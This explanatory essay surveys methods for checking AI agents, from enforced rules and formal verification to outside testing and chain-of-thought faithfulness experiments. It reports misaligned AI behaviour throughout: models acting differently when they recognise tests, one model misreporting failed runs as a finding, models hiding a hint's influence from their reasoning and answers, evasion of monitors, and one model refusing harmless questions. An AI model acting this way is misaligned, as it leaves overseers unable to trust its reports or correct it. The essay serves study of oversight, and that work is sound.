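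Another approach is to help the agent find an alternative. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which applies temporal rules while the model is writing a tool call, so that the finished call complies. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task success rate from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Enforcement can evidently improve an agent's work when the rule is correct and the agent has a way to continue.

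### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a related product that checks what a model says. A customer uploads a document containing its rules. As AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains, the service extracts logical rules and a list of variables from the document. It then produces a report linking each rule to the sentences it came from, so that people can look for translation errors. The customer tests the rules on sample questions and answers before using them to check a model's responses.

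Suppose the invoice company uploads its payment procedure. The extracted rule might require the variable "approved" to be true if the amount exceeds $10,000. If a chatbot then tells an employee to pay an unapproved invoice for $14,500, the service can find the contradiction by logic alone.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for its Automated Reasoning checks, and *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) specifies that this is accuracy "at detecting correct responses from LLMs". The figure measures how well the service judges a model's statements, not what share of an agent's actions are safe. "Up to" makes it a best result, which a customer with a vague or contradictory procedure may not get. The wording could mean either that 99 percent of the responses the service approves are correct or that the service judges 99 percent of all responses correctly.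 AWS repeated the figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*.

Logical deduction from fixed rules and facts introduces no errors, so the remaining errors presumably arise when software translates language into logic. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning*, Cook, who leads Amazon's work in this area, names this translation as one of the biggest challenges. Another is getting people to agree on what their rules mean, a problem Cook says Amazon had when it tried to settle the details of its own access policies.

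### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers hope to go from rules about individual actions to proofs about their consequences. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the best-known version of this idea. Their seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to show that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For an acceptable level of risk ε, the result could have this form:

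**P(harm, according to the world model) ≤ ε**

For the invoice agent, the harm might be a duplicate payment and ε might be one in 100,000. The world model would have to describe how often suppliers send corrected invoices, how they number them and how they word their emails. If it left out corrections that arrive under a new number, the agent could still pay 1041-R even after the verifier proved the bound.

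Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, makes this objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says of the proposal that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He still thinks formal verification belongs among a range of safety methods.

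Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a symbolic description of the physical world that is exact enough. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to rule out certain bugs in its landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson expects the problem to be worse for the most serious AI risks, because a model of those risks would have to include human bodies or minds.

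*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the proposal, singles out these two critiques as the most substantive. Defenders say that the critics hold the proposal to too high a standard. In a reply to Dickson, Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can refer to probabilities, so the approach doesn't have to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Defenders also want to prove narrower things than the critics suppose. Showing that a DNA synthesizer never makes anything harmful to humans would require an enormous advance in biology, but showing that it can't make the pathogens on a given list would not.

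The reply about probabilities doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, because a figure of one in 100,000 depends on the world model as much as a figure of zero does. Narrower properties are a better answer, since some of them need hardly any world model. For example, the approval rule holds whatever suppliers write in their emails, as long as the software controls every route to the bank. A bound on duplicate payments does depend on those emails, so the objection fully applies to it.

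When a guarantee about an AI depends on a world model, developers have good reason to monitor the AI as it runs for events that the model excludes. For example, if a supplier sends a kind of document that the model doesn't allow for, the software could pause the agent and call a person. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic argues that monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee, but this kind of guarantee doesn't cover events that the model excludes.

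In 2026 the proposal was still a research program. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal guarantees about whole tasks for language-model agents. Models have become very good at writing proofs that a proof assistant can check. This helps with the verifier, but a proof can't establish that the world model resembles the world.

### What an enforced rule proves

Suppose the rule is right, the software sees every action and nothing crashes. Let h be the history of the run so far, and let A(h) be the set of actions that the rule permits next. Enforcement then guarantees the following for every action a that the agent takes:

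**a is in A(h)**

If no permitted sequence of actions sends money to an account outside the approved list, the company is protected from such payments even if the agent reasons badly and a fraudulent email persuades it to try to make one.

For the same reason, the guarantee provides no evidence of how the agent chooses within A(h). When 1041-R arrives, the two payment rules permit the agent to pay it, hold it, ask the supplier a question or record it as a replacement for 1041. The company can shrink this set by adding rules, but if only one action were permitted in every situation, the company wouldn't need an agent to make decisions.

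The log of blocked actions contains some evidence about the agent's reasoning. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the gates stopped at least one change in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs. Each block means either that the agent tried something the policy forbids or that the gate was wrong, and an engineer can find out which by reading the log. But the log can reveal only the kinds of mistake that the rules' writers anticipated, and nobody at the invoice company had anticipated 1041-R.

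## Testing an agent's decisions from the outside

The simplest way to judge an agent is to give it cases and count its mistakes. Anyone who can run the agent can do this without seeing its weights or written reasoning. A test can also expose a mistake that no rule-writer anticipated, if a test case triggers it and somebody notices. But people tend to overestimate what even a perfect record proves.

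### The rule of three

As the first section noted, n correct payments in a row rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. To derive this limit, let p be the failure rate, set the chance of a clean record in n independent cases to 5 percent, and solve for p:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

**n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

**p ≈ 3/n**

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, which would mean about 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions. One failure in the 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or nearly 1,600 mistakes in a million.

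The true rate may be far lower, even zero. The rule means only that if the rate were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20.

It is easy to run trials that aren't independent. A company with 100 sample invoices might run each one 30 times and count 3,000 trials. But an agent that reads an invoice correctly once will usually read it correctly again, so the repeats add little information. In the worst case, the company has effectively done only 100 trials, and the limit is 3 percent.

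The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the agent's future work. Suppose one invoice in 200 is a corrected copy under a new number, like 1041-R, and the agent pays every such copy as a new invoice. If the test set contains none, the agent can pass all 3,000 trials and then make 5,000 duplicate payments in the next million invoices, five times the supposed limit. A random sample of 3,000 recent invoices would include about 15 corrected copies and expose the problem. But suppliers change how they write invoices, so even a random sample of past invoices may not represent future ones.

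### Easy questions, asked again and again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how reliably models repeat a success when a question changes slightly. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. The questions in each family test the same skill with different names, wording or layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

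Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of answers that are right. The researchers' stricter score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four questions four times, 16 answers in all. If a model was right c times out of six on one question, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all right is:

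**C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)**

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. Five right answers out of six give 5/15, so one wrong answer lowers the score for that question from 1 to 1/3. The score for the family is the product of the scores for its four questions.

| Model | One answer right | Four answers to one question all right | All 16 answers to a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
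| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored between 96 and 98 percent on single answers but averaged 85.8 percent on whole families. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points on single answers to 29.4 points on families, partly because Opus refused a few harmless questions.

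If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were independent, its 97.8 percent accuracy would produce 16 right answers in a row only about 70 percent of the time. It did so much more often because it got the same few questions wrong nearly every time and was almost perfect on the rest. A tester therefore learns little by repeating a question to such a model, and more by writing a new version of it.

Testing new versions of a question matters because a model can succeed on three and fail on the fourth. Each of the 12 best models failed on only one version in most of the question families where it failed at all. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same version. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed answers. If a company uses a second model to check the first, both may make the same mistake.

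About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. In another 8 percent, the model answered a familiar question instead of the one asked, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The invoice agent made a similar mistake when it treated a corrected copy as a new bill. An answer can also misrepresent the work behind it. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

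Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so these error rates don't apply to everyday requests. The comparison with people is also weaker than the exam's name suggests. Individual people without tools got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-answer scores, and nobody tested people on repeats or variants. The difference between a model's two scores is the best evidence from the exam.

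Agents may have a similar gap between ability and reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that making a system more capable does not automatically make it more reliable. According to Kelly and colleagues, the paper found that agents' consistency from run to run had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

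A low average failure rate offers little protection against fraudsters, because they don't choose their invoices at random. Anyone who finds an invoice that the agent mishandles can keep sending similar ones. The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

By 2022 the best Go programs were much stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it had learned by playing against itself, so its opponent had always been trying to win. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it could make only legal moves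 in the game. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and trained a new adversary, which found an unrelated weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring, which KataGo failed to defend in time. This strategy won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 percent even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

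Both adversaries lost to amateurs at Go. But human experts learned the ring trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo had learned a way of judging whether stones were in danger that worked in nearly all the positions it met but failed on rings. Strong opponents presumably had no reason to build rings, so its earlier victories were also consistent with a general understanding of capture. We could safely infer that understanding from a human champion's victories, because the champion would have learned the basics first and couldn't have won so many games without them.

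KataGo was certainly very skilled, but years of excellent results had not shown whether it would apply a basic concept in a new situation. Someone who relies on a system needs to know that, whether or not a blind spot counts as a lack of understanding. One could argue that it doesn't, since people who understand geometry still fall for optical illusions.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of its practice games started from such positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new adversaries that beat the retrained networks. One of them won 91 percent of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 without using rings, by getting KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. Deeper search was a better defense against this attack than against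 the ring attacks. The added training had not removed the general problem, and a human expert could still copy the attacks.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. For example, an invoice agent might check every delivery receipt for "Sample Supplier Ltd" and skip the check for real suppliers. If an agent recognizes all of its test cases, 3,000 trials without a failure put a limit on its failure rate in cases it takes for tests, but not on its failure rate in real work.

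Some researchers look for signs in a model's writing that it is aware of being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a scoring guide in which a score of 4 or more counts as awareness. Under this guide, the word "test" alone isn't always enough. Coding agents, for example, routinely test software. This method misses whatever the model doesn't write down. In the Anthropic experiment described in the first section, a tool that translates activations found signs of awareness that were absent from Claude's text.

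*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, which compute weighted sums of a model's activations, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use in six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The activations therefore differ between the two kinds of prompt, but the probes might be detecting style or subject matter, and their success doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

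To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior, researchers have to change the awareness and watch the behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) did this with small models (under 14 billion weights). It reports that, on 200 prompts that had produced strong awareness, neutralizing the awareness flipped the models' behavior in 70.58 percent of cases. The researchers chose prompts where they expected a large effect, and the leading models are far larger than those tested, so the figure doesn't show how often a leading model behaves differently in an ordinary test.

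The same paper found that the clues change as models grow. The smallest models relied more on a prompt's format, while those with about 12 billion weights more often reasoned about the situation or recognized a benchmark they had memorized. Testers can remove a telltale format fairly easily, but it is harder to disguise a scenario that is suspicious in itself, such as an unguarded bank account with a note that nobody is watching.

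*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, reports that signs of awareness persisted when researchers reworded the prompts. It also warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A model that can identify a test when asked may not change its behavior during one.

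### Grading work that has no answer key

All these measurements need somebody to decide which answers are right, and that can be difficult even in physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark of very hard questions. For 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that reasoned correctly would have lost marks.

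Much office work has no official answer. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People grade the results against the standards they would apply to a colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all their work.

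In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A program that checked whether the experiment had run and the report was complete might have passed this work, but a person who asked why so many answers were missing could have traced the conclusion to a false premise.

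Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to replace the human graders with them.

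These results come from a single organization with its own tastes, and they depend on which tasks it chose. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Leaving out tasks that models can already do makes the models look worse.

The Remote Labor Index provides a second comparison, in which human evaluators judge whether an agent's work on a paid freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's tests, met this standard on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index began. Because the evaluators compare finished products, a good score is only indirect evidence that the agent made good decisions along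 the way.

### Checking decisions against each other

Some tests don't require anyone to know the right answer, because certain sets of answers can't all be right. Suppose 1041-R must be either a replacement for invoice 1041 or a separate debt. A tester asks the agent, in two separate runs, how likely each possibility is, and it answers 30 percent and 90 percent. Correct probabilities would have to satisfy:

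**P(replacement) + P(separate debt) = 1**

The agent's two probabilities add up to 1.2, so at least one is wrong, whatever the supplier meant. An agent that bet on these figures would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the invoice is a replacement, and 90 cents for one worth $1 if it is a separate debt. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent would spend $1.20 to get back $1 either way.

Preferences allow a similar check. Suppose the agent prefers box supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking of the three fits those preferences. If the agent starts with A and will pay $10 each time to switch to a supplier it prefers, it will switch to C, then B, then back to A, spending $30 to return to its original supplier.

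A tester can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question or the order of the options. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which studies how well models can stand in for people in surveys, reports results for both changes. People gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about 85 percent of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90 percent of the time, and the other eight always did. Reversing the options in a question about interest in politics changed the share of people choosing a given answer by 4.4 percentage points. The change was at most half a point for three models but 10.6 points for Mistral.

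In a survey, too much consistency is a defect because the models are supposed to resemble people. Consistency would be welcome in a payments agent, but an agent can be consistent without reasoning soundly. A model that answered "agree" to everything would give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, and an agent that always preferred the supplier whose name came first in the alphabet would never have circular preferences.

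The invoice agent could pass all of these tests and still pay 1041-R. If it assigns probability 1 to every unfamiliar invoice number being a new debt and 0 to the alternative, its probabilities add up correctly, and it will make the same payment however the supplier words the email. Consistent errors are also common in practice. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, about half of the average model's shortfall on whole families came from questions it got wrong all six times.

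A better test for this fault is to change something that should matter. The tester could delete the email's sentence explaining that 1041-R replaces 1041, then run the case again. If the agent pays in both versions, the sentence probably had little effect on its decision. If it holds the invoice only when the sentence is there, the sentence made a difference. But the agent may have reacted to the word "replaces" without working out that both invoices were for the same boxes.

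## Experiments on the reasoning an agent writes down

An agent that writes "1041-R replaces 1041, and both are for the same boxes" in its chain of thought has apparently done more than react to the word "replaces" in the supplier's email, but a model can write such a sentence and then act for another reason. To find out whether the written reasoning affects what the model does, some researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the model mentions it in its chain of thought. Others put an error into the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

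### Adding a hint

As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that misleading features of a question, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

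The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions with and without a hint. It gives the same answer both times in 380 cases, switches to the hinted answer in 100, and switches to some other answer in 20. In 40 of the 100, the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason. The faithfulness rate is then:

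**40 / 100 = 40 percent**

Some of the 100 switches may be unrelated to the hint, because any change in wording can change an uncertain model's answer. If 10 of them are unrelated, and none of those 10 mentions the hint, the rate among the rest is 40 out of 90, or 44 percent.

Young applied this design to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions from general exams and graduate-level science. Five hints that added text produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. A sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced too few switches to analyze in the same way.

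Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. By this measure the faithfulness rate was 69.7 percent overall, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently score higher, and neither did models that wrote more. Young also scored the same cases another way, with a keyword search followed by a vote among three other models on the cases where the search found nothing:

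| What the hint told the model | Cases | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
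| A stolen answer key contains this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The results for the professor hint depend heavily on the definition. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds passes a keyword search. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the argument depended on the professor, found that it did in only about half the cases. The method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B is first by the keyword method, with 98.9 percent, and seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3 percent.

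A faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often hints sway the model. Qwen3.5-27B had a much better rate than Seed-1.6-Flash but followed about twice as many hints, so each model had roughly 400 cases in which a hint changed the answer and the chain of thought did not openly rely on it. A company worried about hidden influences would want to know both the faithfulness rate and how often the model follows hints.

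### What the final answer leaves out

Models that reason at length produce a chain of thought and a final answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had followed a hint and searched both texts for words connected with it, such as "professor" or "stolen". The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 percent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 percent, only in the final answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent.

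The models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, followed a hint 819 times. Its chain of thought contained some of the words in 93 percent of those cases, but its final answer never did. For Qwen3.5-27B, 19.6 percent of cases had the words in the chain of thought but not in the final answer.

*Lie to Me* suggests that models recognize a hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The instructions told the model to select exactly one option, and an answer that is little more than a letter leaves out good reasons as well as bad ones. The keyword lists also include "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in a chain of thought that has nothing to do with the hint.

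A reviewer who sees only an agent's final messages will miss much of what the agent wrote about its reasons. A company that uses an agent therefore needs to keep the agent's chain of thought, but some developers give customers only a summary, and even the summary may be missing. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

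### Corrupting a step

The hint experiment tests whether an influence on the answer appears in the written reasoning. Researchers edit the written reasoning to test whether it influences the answer. Suppose a question asks how many pens remain if someone buys three packs of four and gives two away. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10". A researcher changes the first step to "3 × 4 = 17", deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. The model may follow the error and write "17 − 2 = 15". It may also correct the mistake explicitly, or continue to 10 without mentioning it.

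Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with three small models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. The table gives the share of cases in which the model followed the error to a wrong answer:

| Tasks | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
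| Exam questions in many subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma, which provided 21,238 of the cases, followed errors more often on tasks where it is less accurate. It normally gets 86.5 percent of the math problems right, 74.8 percent of the exam questions and 57.9 percent of the puzzles. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained specifically to reason, rarely followed errors and fits this pattern less closely.

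The type of error could have explained Gemma's results, since the researchers changed numbers in the math problems but inserted false statements in the other tasks. To rule this out, they put false statements into the math problems, and Gemma followed only 6.5 percent of them. When they changed numbers in a harder kind of arithmetic, Gemma followed 64.5 percent of the changes. The pattern also appeared among exam questions with the same format, where the rate ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in a category called global facts.

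The rates for the puzzles are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's cases and found that the model had followed the error in 24 percent of the puzzles, compared with the software's count of 44 percent. They found rates of 15 percent for exam questions and zero for math problems, so the puzzles still had the highest rate and the math problems the lowest.

A model understandably needs its written reasoning more when a problem is hard. A person can add two small numbers whatever is on the page, but may carry a wrong subtotal through a long calculation. So a model that ignores a planted error hasn't necessarily given a false account of its reasoning. Jia and Mu point out that it may solve the problem internally in just the way its original chain of thought described. Ignoring a false step is also what an agent's owner would want it to do.

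Jia and Mu see a dilemma in monitoring chains of thought, because on easy tasks the text has little effect on the answer, while on hard tasks the model follows a wrong step before a monitor can intervene. The problem on hard tasks is less serious when an agent's payments go through separate software that can hold them until a person or another program has read the reasoning.

### Why the rates differ so much

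Published rates for a single model can differ widely. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39 percent, while Young reported 74.8 or 94.8 percent, depending on the scoring method. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may have made them easier to mention, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

The results of experiments that edit the chain of thought depend just as much on the details. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. Deleting a sentence changed the label 0.1 percent of the time for GPT-5.4 and 88.3 percent for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. They conclude that GPT-5.4's reasoning is decorative and o4-mini's is genuine.

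Neither conclusion is reliable. GPT-5.4 gave several reasons for labeling the review "very, very slow" negative, and any one of them was enough, so removing one would not change the answer even if the model had used them all. The figure for o4-mini is suspiciously high, since a model that picked one of two labels at random would change its answer only about half the time. Even shuffling the sentences changed o4-mini's answer in 91 percent of cases. Perhaps the model often failed to answer in the expected form and the software recorded this as a change.

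The results for another model, Kimi-K2.5, raise the same suspicion. It labeled 3 percent of reviews correctly when asked to answer without reasoning, and none when Basu and Chakraborty tried stricter wordings. Guessing would get about half the reviews right, so scores this low may not support their inference that Kimi can't do the task without reasoning.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides measures of faithfulness into contextual, parametric and mechanistic ones. Tests that use hints or planted errors are contextual because they change the text. In a parametric test, researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and check whether the answer changes. In a mechanistic test, they examine the model's internal computation. Training that improves a model's score on one measure may not improve its score on another. A faithfulness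 rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which influence the researchers tested and what they counted as the model acknowledging it.

### Useful reasoning that scores as unfaithful

According to Young's summary, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even when it is unfaithful. For example, a monitor may only need to notice that an agent is about to pay a fraudster, which doesn't require a complete account of the agent's reasons.

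The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. A model can follow a professor's hint without mentioning it, but to move money through five accounts while keeping each transfer below a reporting limit, it may need to write down the amounts, which a monitor could then read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) supports this point. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitors when told to, but OpenAI saw no evidence that it could hide its reasoning within ordinary, unrelated text.

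Researchers call the relevant property monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behavior from what it sees. OpenAI tests this by having a second model read the chain of thought and answer a question, such as whether a hint influenced the result. If the monitor detects a share t of the real cases and correctly clears a share s of the others, its score is:

**t × s**

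A monitor that detects 90 percent of the influenced answers and clears 80 percent of the rest scores 0.72, while one that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none.

On these tests, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when nobody had asked Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter or empty chains of thought, which left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when Astra wrote more.

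In two tests it did not. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Across all the tests, monitors that saw only actions and final answers also did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

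The UK AI Security Institute measured how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. It estimates that Astra can solve competition math problems that typically take a person 30.9 minutes about half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is even roughly right, METR's argument covers fewer tasks than it did in 2025, because leading models now need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

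### How training changes the chain of thought

Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and an algorithm reinforces the ones that score well. If the score depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly reward the model for an accurate or readable chain of thought. Basu and Chakraborty cite an experiment by Han and colleagues in which such training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. In Chen and colleagues' study, some models learned during training to exploit hints that earned a high score, but mentioned those hints less than 2 percent of the time.

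Something similar may have happened to Astra. Its ability to control what appears in its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalize the chain of thought directly. The cause is still under investigation. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models. Readers can generally follow it, but it contains phrases with no clear meaning more often.

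*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that made chains of thought more informative to a monitor. On safety tests, it improved monitorability while making the reasoning shorter. The researchers suggest that it works by tying the final action more closely to the written reasoning. They also rewarded models simply for writing more, which in several tests produced longer reasoning that was harder to monitor.

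*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes to reward a model for mentioning the cues that influence it. One model checks whether the answer is the one the cue points to, and a separate check determines whether the chain of thought openly gives the cue as a reason:

| | Gives the cue as a reason | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the answer the cue points to | +4 | −2 |
| Chooses another answer | −2 | 0 |

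This rewards a model for following the cue as well as for admitting that it did. A model that ignores a misleading cue gets 0, while one that follows it and admits doing so gets 4. If the company trained its invoice agent this way, with the words "final notice" as the cue, the highest reward would go to an agent that paid because of those words and wrote that it had. Its reasoning would be more faithful but no better. A developer could avoid this by adding a separate reward for the right decision.

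### Faithful accounts of bad reasoning, and the reverse

The agent's original reasoning about 1041-R may have been faithful. The agent wrote that the ledger contained no payment for 1041-R and that the invoice was therefore new. If an engineer changes the second statement to "1041-R replaces an invoice we have already paid" and lets the agent continue, and the agent then holds the payment, that is good evidence that the original statement affected the decision. The reasoning was still unsound, because the email contradicted the claim that the invoice was new.

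Now suppose a different agent holds payment on invoice 1041-R. It writes that, according to the email, this is a corrected copy of an invoice the company has already paid, so nothing more is due. The argument is sound, since each step follows and the evidence supports every premise. But when the engineer changes the invoice number to 1062 and leaves the email otherwise unchanged, the agent pays. It had held the payment because of the "-R", not because of the argument it wrote, so it will pay twice the next time a supplier sends a correction under an ordinary number.

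If faithful reasoning tended to produce right answers, a company could at least use one as a rough sign of the other. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, looked for such a relationship in five open models of 3 to 30 billion weights, using math problems and questions that require facts from several sources. They did not use hints. A capable model first worked out which earlier steps logically support each step and the final answer. The researchers then measured how much the model's predictions depended on those supporting steps (D₂) and how much they depended, in addition, on other earlier steps (D₁):

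**unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)**

If D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 4, unfaithfulness is 20 percent. As a check, the researchers gave the largest model an answer that an expert supposedly endorsed and told it not to mention the endorsement. The unfaithfulness of its final step rose on all three sets of questions, as it should have.

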